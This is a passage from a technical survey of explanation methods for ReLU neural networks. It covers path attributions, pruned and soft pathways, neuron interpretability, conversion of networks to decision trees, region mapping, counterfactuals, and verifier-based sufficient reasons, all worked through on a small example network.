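Selected paths had the best insertion score on all three networks but did not have the best deletion score on any of them. Their insertion lead on VGG-16 was only 0.008, and even plain saliency had a better deletion score on CIFAR-10. Lim and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to objects that fill most of these tiny images, and they note that other depths give more competitive deletion scores. But larger depths tended to improve insertion on CIFAR-10, so a user would have to decide which test to tune for, unlike with saliency and input times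 gradient, which have no such settings.

Both tests run the network itself and need no human judgment of which pixels should matter. Roughly, a high insertion score means that the top-ranked pixels are enough for the network to predict the class, and a low deletion score means that the network needs them to predict it. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. On VGG-16, for example, Guided GradCAM ranked second at insertion but last, by a wide margin, at deletion.

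The tests use only the order of the features and not the size of their scores. With zeros as the blank input, the small network can follow only two orders at (1, 4):

| Order | Scores during insertion | Scores during deletion |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ first | 1, 5, 3 | 3, 1, 1 |
| x₁ first | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 5, 1 |

Ranking x₂ first gives the better score on both tests. Multiplying the weights of the map for path A–C by the input gives (−1, 4). Input times gradient gives (−2, 0), and integrated gradients gives (−1.2, 3.2). All three methods rank x₂ first, so they score the same, although they give x₂ different values. Because the tests use only the ranking, a formula whose values are all off by a factor of a thousand would score the same as an exact one.

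Like other forms of pixel removal, both tests rely on unnatural images. They also don't check the claim specific to path methods, that particular hidden units were responsible for the decision. Checking it would require switching off hidden units instead of pixels.

### Pathways that keep the output

Some researchers had already used such a test to select units. They looked for the smallest group of hidden units that leaves the network's response unchanged when the rest are set to zero, an approach known as pruning. One such method removed about 87% of the units in VGG-16 without changing the prediction. It appears to solve the problem with partial selections, since the selected units reproduce the output.

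Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, show that a pruned network can reproduce the original output using units that had no part in producing it. Removing one unit changes the inputs to later units and may turn on some that were off. In the small network at (4, 5), for example, A is 1, B is 5 and C is off because its z is 1 − 5 + 2 = −2. Removing B raises C's z to 3, so C switches on and the score goes from −1 to 2.

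To find out how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm that never removes a unit while it is off. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been off in the original network. This result shows what the pruning objective permits, but with the published method and its usual starting values, the figure was about 8%.

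Their own selection rule again uses contributions. The simpler version scores each unit by |a · ∂f/∂a|, where a is the unit's output. This approximates the size of the change in f when the unit is set to 0, so a unit that is already off always gets 0. At (1, 4), A gets 3, B gets 1 and C gets 4, so keeping the two highest-scoring units gives the same A–C pathway as before.

This version is a local attribution inside the network and has the same weakness as the gradient. At (4, 5), C is off and blocks everything below it, so every unit scores 0. The second version applies integrated gradients to hidden units, with zeros as the baseline. As A and B rise together from 0 to their actual values, C stays on until they are halfway there, so A gets 0.5 and B gets −2.5. These add up to −2, which is the change in the score from 1 with both units at zero to −1 at their actual values.

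Khakzar and colleagues then use the gradient of the selected pathway as an attribution for the input. They prove that the pathway is linear within a ball around the input, and they report that scoring hidden units this way gives better input attributions than scoring pixels directly. They also generated images that maximize the network's response when it is restricted to one pathway. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced images of figs, while most of the pruned pathways produced unrelated images. This is good evidence that the selected units carry information about the object. However, the exact linear formula describes only the pathway. For A and C, it is still −x₁ + x₂ + 1, which gives 4.

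### Keeping every path

One can also keep all the paths and change their weights instead of dropping some. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) replace the on/off gates with soft ones in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. They call the result a soft pullback (excitation pullback in an earlier version). They use soft gates because a unit whose z is barely positive would often be off for slightly different inputs. If z is normally distributed around its current value with standard deviation σ, the unit is on with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability becomes the gate.

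Each neuron path's contribution is then multiplied by the product of its gates. With σ = 1, the gates at (1, 4) are 0.999 for A, 0.841 for B and almost exactly 1 for C. Path A–C keeps nearly all its weight and B–C keeps 84%, so the result is (−1.84, 0.16) instead of (−2, 0). Feature x₂ gets a small positive weight because B is close to switching off. This method resembles the softplus repair by Dombrowski and colleagues but leaves the score unchanged.

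Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with soft pullbacks in four explanation procedures and compared the results on 1,000 ImageNet images with five quality measures. On two ReLU networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, the pullbacks did clearly better in 33 of the 40 comparisons. On ResNet-50, infidelity fell from 83.3 for the gradient to 6.0 for the soft pullback, and the largest change in the explanation map under small changes to the input fell from 0.95 to 0.12.

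The stability result is expected, since the gates no longer change abruptly, and earlier work had already shown that some averaging of gradients minimizes infidelity. Correlation-based measures, which ignore the overall scale of the scores, gave more mixed results, so part of the improvement in infidelity may come from scale.

Following the pullback for several steps changes the image, and photographs of other things begin to show an ostrich's neck and beak. The pictures are far clearer than those from the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation also produced clear pictures, so clarity alone is not evidence of a correct explanation. On ResNet-50, the iterative maps for different classes were also more alike than the gradient maps, with a similarity of 0.212 against 0.002. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features, which is plausible but needs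 a separate test.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also keeps every path but sorts them by sign. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players walk from the output toward the input. At each unit the player whose turn it is stops if the unit is off. Otherwise the walk moves at random to the layer below, with larger weights more likely, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When the walk reaches an input feature, the player in turn shows whether the path has a positive or a negative effect. The gradient is the difference between the two totals. For the small network at (1, 4), they are:

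| Feature | Positive paths | Negative paths | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These totals show the cancellation in x₂ without the need to select a path, and subtracting them gives the exact gradient. They still depend on how the network is wired, because with the extra units D and E the totals for x₁ would be 10 and 12, although their difference would stay at −2.

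The same framework treats a heat map as a summary of a probability distribution over neuron paths, so very different calculations can produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* measures the distance between two such distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no shared paths). When a trained network's layers were randomized from the output down, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test, the distance rose sharply after the first layer was randomized and stayed high. Some maps kept much of their structure even when all the weights were random. Across images, the distance between the distributions was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the maps.

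The distance is limited because it compares units by their position in the network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the function but moves probability to different paths. A large distance therefore shows that the two calculations use different units, but they may still do the same thing.

The game's temperature setting controls how strongly the walk concentrates on the dominant paths. On a vision transformer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of attribution that fell on the labeled object from 0.461 to 0.723. On VGG-16, the version of the game tuned for this measure scored 0.685, compared with 0.613 for the best older rule, but older rules did better when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that concentrating on fewer paths can remove evidence that the network used outside the object. A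 map more focused on the object may therefore be less faithful, as when path selection drops B.

### Whether single neurons are readable

A path explanation is stated in terms of hidden units, so it is useful only if people can work out what those units respond to and what they do. Lim and colleagues assume that units in the upper layers represent features such as a fox's eye. For several years the usual view was more pessimistic. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in Inception v1, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If C were such a neuron, knowing that the decision ran through A and C would explain little.

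The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. Superposition would be a serious problem for path methods, because the exact expansion sums over the network's own neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that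 both share.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Both estimates could be right, since one can label most neurons without understanding how they work together.

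Evidence about what a neuron passes on is more useful for path explanations than evidence about what activates it, because the term for a path includes both. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that seems uninterpretable from the inputs that activate it may therefore have a clear role on a particular path.

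In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fired. Simulating a neuron from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it, though only for strong activations. The descriptions are therefore informative but incomplete, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

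Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without any extra training. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Most of this evidence comes from language models, while the path experiments above mainly used image classifiers, for which the evidence is less favorable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons gave a less complete and less interpretable account of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. Cammarata found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable in versions retrained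 with newer architectural features. This is encouraging for anyone about to train a network, but VGG-16 dates from the same period as Inception v1, and its neurons may be no easier to interpret.

Even with a perfect label on every neuron, a person could read only a tiny fraction of the paths through them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, but a sparse description of a large model can still include many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

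## Decision paths and maps of regions

Neuron paths divide one input's score among the units that produced it, while a decision path records, in order, which units the input turned on and off. Inputs with the same decision path share a linear region, so a list of all the decision paths is a complete map of what the network computes. The map can be exact for every possible input, but most networks have far too many regions for anyone to read it.

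A decision tree arranges the paths as a series of yes-or-no tests, in which each answer determines the next test, until a leaf gives the result. Most decision trees test one feature at a time, which makes small ones easy to follow by hand. A ReLU unit responds to a weighted sum of features, so its test is a condition such as x₁ + x₂ > 4, which has a slanted border. Single-feature tests can only approximate that border with a staircase, and Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) point out in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* that matching it exactly would take infinitely many.

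### The tree of a ReLU network

Nguyen and colleagues convert a trained network into a tree with an algorithm called EC-DT:

1. Make each unit in the first hidden layer a test of whether its z is above zero, with one level of the tree per unit.
2. On each branch, set the outgoing weights of the units that are off to zero. Every z in the next layer is then a linear formula in the input.
3. Test those units in the same way, and continue to the last hidden layer.
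4. Write the output's linear formula at each leaf, and delete any leaf whose tests contradict each other.

(The published pseudocode has the inequalities for "on" and "off" the wrong way round.)

The small network has three hidden units and therefore 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns. Six of them occur:

| A: is x₂ > x₁? | B: is x₁ + x₂ > 4? | C | Formula at the leaf | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On, if x₁ < 3 | y = −2x₁ + 5 | Positive if x₁ < 2.5 |
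| On | On | Off, if x₁ ≥ 3 | y = −1 | Negative |
| On | Off | Always on | y = −x₁ + x₂ + 1 | Positive |
| Off | On | On, if x₁ + x₂ < 6 | y = −x₁ − x₂ + 5 | Positive if x₁ + x₂ < 5 |
| Off | On | Off, if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 | y = −1 | Negative |
| Off | Off | Always on | y = 1 | Positive |

The two missing patterns, which have both B and C off, are impossible because C's z is at least 2 whenever B is off. The input (1, 4) passes the tests x₂ > x₁, x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ < 3, and reaches the leaf y = −2x₁ + 5, which gives 3.

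Villani and McBurney (2023) proved in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree of this type with the same output on all inputs. Aytekin (2022) claims in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that exact equivalence holds for any activation function. But with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, no finite tree with linear formulas at its leaves can match the network exactly.

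The tree adds no information to what is already in the weights, and it can be far longer. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because a network reuses the same weights on many branches, while a tree written out in full has to repeat them.

It can also be longer than the decision requires. The table implies a much simpler rule for the small network's class:

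- If x₂ > x₁, the class is positive when x₁ < 2.5.
- Otherwise, the class is positive when x₁ + x₂ < 5.

This rule is correct for every input and does not test B or C. EC-DT would not find it, because its tree reproduces the whole computation, not just the class.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that uses linear programming to check whether any input can reach a branch, and adds the branch only if one can. It then splits a leaf further if inputs there get different classes. For the small network, these rules would give eight leaves, still twice as many as the simple rule needs. With the number of inputs, outputs and layers fixed, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers.

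Chang and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks trained for two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Each conversion took less than a minute. The trees were for verification software, which checks whether a controller reaches its goal from every starting point in a given range. Using the tree instead of the network made this check up to 21 times faster for the car and twice as fast for the pole. A program can work through thousands of leaves, so a tree too large to explain anything to a person may still be useful for verification.

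### Building only the branches that data visit

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size of the tree by building it only for the regions that a dataset reaches. Its algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs all the data through the network one layer at a time and records which activation patterns occur. For each pattern, it computes the next layer's formulas once and adds a node that stores the data points that reached it. RENTT covers the same regions as OpenBox but arranges them as a tree.

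Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification datasets, using networks of increasing size, and fitted a power law to the results:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Running time grows as the number of hidden units to the power | 1.3–1.5 | About 19 |
| Memory grows as the number of hidden units to the power | 1.7–1.9 | 8.6–8.7 |
| Extrapolated time for 10,000 hidden units | 3–30 minutes | About 10⁴⁹ years |
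| Extrapolated memory for 10,000 hidden units | 31–630 GB | More than 10²³ GB |

The figures for EC-DT at 10,000 units are unreliable because a power law fitted to small networks doesn't extend to large ones. Each extra unit can double the number of leaves, so the tree can grow exponentially. A complete tree for 10,000 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves.

RENTT's trees grow slowly because a dataset's n inputs can produce at most n patterns, however many units the network has. The Iris dataset, one of the three, describes 150 flowers, so RENTT never needs more than 150 leaves for it. RENTT saves leaves by covering less of the input space, not by describing the whole network more compactly.

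A tree built this way has no branches for patterns missing from the data used to build it. If the data for the small network were (1, 4), (0.5, 3) and (1, 1), the tree would have three leaves and no branch for (4, 5), where A and B are on and C is off. Monke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding branches as new patterns appear, but this requires keeping the original network. They built their trees from both the training and the test data, so the perfect match they report does not show how often a new input would have no branch. This could happen often. In the network that Barua and colleagues trained on spam emails, nearly half of the regions that test emails reached had not occurred in training.

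The method also applies in principle to convolutional and recurrent networks, although the published program handles only fully connected ones. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, becomes a set of comparisons between pairs of values. A recurrent network needs a test for each unit at every time step, so its tree gets deeper as the sequence gets longer.

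### "Ground truth" importance

Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to understand directly, so they summarize each leaf with feature scores, a method they call RENTT-FI. A feature's "effect" is its weight in the leaf's formula, and its "contribution" is that weight times the feature's value. The effect is the signed gradient and the contribution is input times gradient, so computing them doesn't require building a tree.

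Monke and colleagues call RENTT-FI's contributions the ground truth and compare LIME, SHAP and BreakDown against them. BreakDown sets the features to the input's values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. Most of the networks had only 12 hidden units. They measured disagreement by dividing the typical difference between two methods' scores by the typical size of the scores. On regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, RENTT-FI differed from the other methods by 153% to 549%. On classification tasks it differed by 1,696% to 10,379%, while LIME, SHAP and BreakDown differed from one another by at most 496%. Monke and colleagues conclude that the established methods systematically fail to capture the true feature importance.

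That conclusion does not follow. The formula at a leaf is exact, but there are several ways to turn it into scores. One of their test functions shows this well: 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, which a network can learn almost perfectly. Leave out the tiny third term, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. At the input (0.1, 0.2), five reasonable definitions of importance give:

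| Definition | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 1 |
| Weight × value | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight × distance from the average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weight × range | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the output's variance | 0.053 | 0.003 |

All five are exact. The Shapley value ranks x₂ first because x₁ is at its average and so doesn't distinguish this input from the average one. Weight times value ranks x₁ first because it measures both features from zero. Dethise and Canini use weight times range, which is the change in output when a feature moves across all its usual values.

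The last row explains another reported failure. Monke and colleagues also tested Shapley Effects, which scores features for a whole dataset. It gave x₁ a score of 0.057 and x₂ a score of 0.0034. They object that this overstates the relative importance of x₁, whose weight is only four times that of x₂. But Shapley Effects divides up the variance of the output, which depends on the square of each weight. For features with the same spread, the ratio should be 16 to 1. The measured ratio is about 17 to 1, so the method worked as intended.

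Weight times value also depends on where a feature's scale starts. Suppose someone records x₁ in the small network as its distance above 1. At (1, 4) the recorded value is 0 and the formula becomes y = −2 × 0 + 3, so the contribution of x₁ changes from −2 to 0, although the network's prediction stays the same. Monke and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so their ground truth measures each feature from its lowest value in the data. They note that people can interpret "importance" differently and that a comparison may favor one interpretation.

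Villani and McBurney state when a leaf's formula determines the Shapley values. If the input, the baseline and every mixture of their features lie in the same linear region, the score of feature i is its weight times its change from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For the small network at (1, 4) with the baseline (2, 3), this correctly gives (2, 0). With the baseline (0, 0), the mixtures fall in other regions, and the formula gives (−2, 0) instead of the true Shapley values, (−1, 3).

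The very large differences on classification tasks may have another cause. Monke and colleagues also ran the established methods on each network and then on its tree, and the scores often differed by more than 200%. They take this as a failure of implementation invariance. But LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so apart from sampling noise they cannot give different results for two models with the same outputs. Noise probably doesn't explain the differences for BreakDown, whose scores usually differed by less than 5% on regression tasks. More likely, the network and the tree returned different things, such as probabilities and raw scores. This mismatch would also inflate the gap between RENTT-FI, which works on raw scores, and the other methods.

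Combining the leaves into one score for the whole network requires choosing how to weight their regions. RENTT-FI averages over regions with equal weight, so a region with one data point has as much influence as a region with a thousand. Its average effect can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. For example, the function |x| has a slope of −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and these average to 0 although x is the only input. Dethise and Canini instead weight each region by its volume, which gives a large region with no data more influence than a small region with many data points.

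### Mapping every region

Dethise and Canini find every linear region within a chosen part of the input space, including regions that contain no data. They write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. In essence, the program splits each unit's z into a positive part h and a negative part s:

z = h − s, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

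A binary variable t forces s to be 0 when t = 1 and h to be 0 when t = 0. At least one of h and s is therefore always zero, so the unit's output is h. For unit B at (1, 4), z is 1, so h = 1, s = 0 and t = 1. At (0.5, 3), z is −0.5, so h = 0, s = 0.5 and t = 0.

A standard solver searches for any input that satisfies all the conditions, and the values of t give that input's activation pattern. Dethise and Canini then add a condition that excludes this pattern and run the solver again, repeating until no solution remains and the list of patterns is complete. For the small network, the search would stop after finding the six patterns in the table. Each pattern gives a linear formula and a validity region.

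The user can also restrict the search by output, for instance to inputs where a particular class has the highest score. A final softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the program can compare the scores before the softmax is applied. To explain why one class scored higher than the runner-up, Dethise and Canini report the weights of the difference between the two scores.

Dethise and Canini's main example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. It has 25 inputs, including recent download speeds, recent delays and the amount of video already in the buffer. Its six outputs correspond to bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (Kbps). They held 23 inputs at their averages and mapped how the decision changed with the other two, buffer length and download speed. As expected, the chosen bitrate rose as either one increased. But it jumped from 750 to 1,850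 Kbps, and the network did not choose 1,200 Kbps anywhere on the map.

The exact map shows that the network never chooses 1,200 Kbps anywhere in the slice, whereas a grid of test inputs might have missed a thin strip where it did. Pensieve could still choose 1,200 Kbps when the other 23 inputs take different values. The slice may also contain combinations of inputs that never occur in real streaming. Searching the full input space would settle whether Pensieve ever chooses 1,200 Kbps, if the solver could finish.

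In a second example, Dethise and Canini tested whether a network had learned what it should. They trained a network with 64 hidden units on a function of five inputs. The function uses different inputs in each quarter of the (x₁, x₂) square, so the relevant features are known. In most places the network gave these features the largest weights, but in several small areas a feature that had no effect on the true function outranked one that did. These are errors in what the network learned, and the map shows exactly where they occur. Given the same computing time, LIME and SHAP could explain only scattered points.

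The maps were less useful for choosing which features to keep. A network trained on all 24 features of a credit dataset had a test accuracy of 0.740. Retraining it on only the 12 features with the largest total weights lowered its accuracy to 0.684.

Dethise and Canini state that the method does not scale to large networks and is not suitable for vision or language models. It also requires features that people can understand. Their examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but the solving time has no upper limit and varied widely between networks of similar complexity.

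### "Why" and "why not"

People often want to know why a network did not make a different decision. Woods and colleagues, whose "why" explanations list the conditions for a region and its class, answer this by searching outward from the input's region:

1. Check whether the input's own region contains any input of the other class. If it does, the explanation is the inequality that separates the two classes there.
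2. If not, change one unit in the activation pattern from on to off or the reverse, and check whether the new region exists and contains the other class. Try every unit in turn.
3. If no single change works, try every pair of units, then every group of three, and so on.
4. Stop at the first region that contains the other class, and return the conditions for the units that changed.

At (1, 4), the search ends at step 1. The class is positive rather than negative because −2x₁ + 5 > 0, which means x₁ < 2.5.

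At (5, 4), A is off, B is on and C is off. The score is −1 throughout this region, so the method has to look at other regions. Changing A alone leads to another region where the score is always −1, and changing B alone gives an impossible pattern. Changing C alone leads to the region where y = −x₁ − x₂ + 5, which contains positive inputs. The explanation is therefore C's condition, that the class is not positive because x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6.

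Reversing the condition in this answer is not enough to change the class. At (3.5, 2), for example, x₁ + x₂ is 5.5, which is below 6, but the score is −0.5 and the class is still negative. The sum must fall below 5. The algorithm checks the class condition when it searches the new region but leaves it out of the explanation.

Changing the fewest units also need not lead to the nearest input of the other class, because the number of changed units depends on how the network is wired, while distance depends on the features. In the region the algorithm finds, the closest positive inputs to (5, 4) are just beyond (3, 2), at a distance of 2.83. If both A and C change, the formula becomes y = −2x₁ + 5, and the class is positive just beyond (2.5, 4), at a distance of 2.5. This alternative changes one feature instead of two, so it would probably be better advice for someone who wants a different decision.

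Several regions may also be the same number of changes away, and the answer then depends on the order in which the algorithm tries them. In the worst case the algorithm must check every pattern, although Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much earlier in practice.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the decision. PICE (Polyhedral Complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations), which Villani and others published in 2024, finds such explanations using a complete list of the regions. With this list, one can compute the nearest input of the other class in each region and choose the closest, which for (5, 4) would give the change to x₁ alone. According to Woods and colleagues, PICE provably gives minimal and exact explanations, but finding all the regions is generally infeasible even for small networks. A faster version, PICE-Fast, lacks the exact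 guarantee but gives a lower bound on the probability that its explanation is accurate.

### Length and readability

Pensieve has 896 hidden units and 25 inputs, so describing a single region could take up to 896 inequalities, one per unit, with more than 22,000 coefficients in total. Removing redundant inequalities shortens the list, but it may still be unreadable. Woods and colleagues suggest training networks with more zero weights so that each condition involves fewer features, but this does not help with a network already in use.

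Woods and colleagues also propose describing a region by its corners. If the inputs of the small network run from 0 to 5, the positive part of the region around (1, 4) has the corners (0, 4), (2, 2), (2.5, 2.5), (2.5, 5) and (0, 5). They incorrectly state that a region in D dimensions has at most 2ᴰ corners, as a box does, and that the description therefore wouldn't grow with the network. This region has five corners in two dimensions, one more than their limit allows, and more units can add more corners.

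A much shorter description gives only the lowest and highest value of each feature, which are 0 and 2.5 for x₁ and 2 and 5 for x₂. These ranges are easy to read but not exact, because they include points outside the region, such as (1, 2.5), where the region's formula gives 3 and the network gives 2.5.

Dethise and Canini's two-feature maps are probably the most readable of these formats, since they show at a glance where a decision changes. For a network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, they draw the regions over age and length of stay, then chart the weights of all 11 features for selected regions, which conveys more than the map alone. The user still has to choose the two features, and a map of one slice can miss behavior that appears when a third feature changes.

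Nguyen and colleagues also describe Extended C-Net, which produces a shorter but approximate tree than EC-DT. It trains an ordinary decision tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer, then rewrites the tree's tests in terms of the input features. In their experiments, Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees, while EC-DT matched the networks more closely. The rewritten tests can combine many features, so the rules in a small tree may still be hard to understand.

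There is little evidence on whether people can use any of these explanations. Nguyen and colleagues count the rules and the conditions in each rule, which measures how long an explanation is but not whether people understand it. Dethise and Canini interpret their own maps. Monke and colleagues and Woods and colleagues say their explanations still need testing with users. Woods and colleagues also mention regulators, and give autonomous ships as a possible application. A test could give people a tree, a map or a list of conditions and ask them to predict the network's decision on new inputs.

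## Conditions that guarantee a decision

In the small network, Woods and colleagues' method gives three conditions at (1, 4), two of which involve x₂. The positive class doesn't depend on those two, because when x₁ is 1 the class is positive for any value of x₂. An explanation of only the class can therefore leave out x₂.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the class in this way. Formally, a set S is a sufficient reason for the class of an input x if, for every input x′ in a stated domain,

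x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S implies class(x′) = class(x)

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, because x is the only input that matches x on every feature. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) compute minimal reasons for neural networks using abduction, the branch of logic concerned with finding hypotheses that would explain an observation. Minimal reasons are therefore also called abductive explanations.

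### The domain

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines the domain as a box, with a lowest and highest value for each feature. Suppose both features of the small network range from 0 to 4. At (1, 4):

- If x₂ is free and x₁ stays at 1, the score is always between 1 and 3, so the class is always positive.
- If x₁ is free and x₂ stays at 4, the class can change. For example, (3, 4) has a score of −1.

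The only minimal reason is therefore x₁ = 1.

Other researchers let each feature move by at most some amount ε from its value in the input. With ε = 1, every allowed input around (1, 4) is positive, so the empty set is a sufficient reason and no feature is needed. Feature x₁ becomes necessary only when ε reaches 1.5. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) shows the same effect for an image of a handwritten 0. When each pixel could change by only 1% of its range, no pixel was needed, and more pixels became necessary as the allowed change grew.

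An attribution gives each feature a signed amount, but a reason does not. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution of −1.2, yet x₁ = 1 guarantees the positive class. Both results are correct, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the network's output but never by enough to change the class.

The condition x₁ = 1 is also stricter than necessary. Any x₁ below 2.5 guarantees a positive class, and 2.5 is the limit because (2.5, 4) has a score of 0. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) finds such wider conditions with Craig interpolation. A solver first proves that the input's values and the network's equations rule out a different class. Interpolation then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the input that is still enough to rule out that class.

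*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds conditions on hidden units. For instance, at (0.5, 3) in the small network, the condition "B is off" alone guarantees a positive class, because it makes C's z at least 2.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal reason is the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in the input.
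2. Free one feature and ask a verifier whether the class can now change anywhere in the domain.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

One pass over the features is enough because a feature that could change the class when few others were free can still change it when more are free. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) notes that the algorithm makes exactly one check per feature, or 784 checks for an MNIST image.

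A verifier is a program that either proves a property for every input in a set or finds a counterexample. For a ReLU network, it can use the same kind of mixed-integer program as Dethise and Canini, with added conditions that the input is in the domain and that the network assigns it a different class. In the small network with x₁ = 1, the verifier must consider three activation patterns. Their scores are 1, x₂ (where x₂ is between 1 and 3) and 3, so y ≤ 0 is impossible. Testing sample values of x₂ could not prove this, because x₂ can take infinitely many values.

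The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes attaching a certificate to each verdict, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the middle pattern above, the constraints x₂ ≥ 1 and 0 ≥ x₂ add up to 0 ≥ 1. Anyone can check this with exact arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

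VeriX also keeps the counterexample for each feature that has to stay fixed, so a user can see how the class would change. For x₁ at (1, 4), the counterexample could be (3, 4). VeriX's explanation of a handwritten 2 included black background pixels as well as the white stroke. Wu and colleagues explain that certain pixels must not be white for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3.

### When there are several reasons

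An input can have more than one minimal reason. At (1, 0.5) in the small network, either x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0.5 alone guarantees the positive class on the box. The deletion algorithm returns whichever feature it tries to delete last. If the box went up to 5, only x₁ = 1 would still guarantee the positive class, because (5, 0.5) is classified as negative.

This example also shows why the algorithm cannot test each feature separately and then free all that pass. Each feature passes when the other is fixed, but freeing both allows (3, 4), which is negative.

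Ignatiev and colleagues found that the order in which pixels are tried considerably changes the explanation of an image. When they went from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels in the lower part of the image. Starting with the pixels farthest from the center gave an explanation concentrated around the middle. Both explanations were correct, so a pixel missing from one minimal reason may appear in another, and a single explanation is not enough to show that a pixel is irrelevant.

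Testing the pixels in a good order also gives a smaller set. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. On MNIST this left 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Local attributions are well suited to choosing the order, because a poor ranking makes the explanation longer but can't make it false.

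*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes a subset-minimal reason, from which no feature can be dropped, from a cardinally minimal one, which has the fewest features possible. The smallest reasons take much longer to find. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, Ignatiev and colleagues' subset-minimal reasons had 11.4 features on average and took 0.06 seconds, while the smallest had 9.4 and took 2.9 seconds. On MNIST, they could not find any smallest reasons within an hour.

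### The dispute over Shapley values

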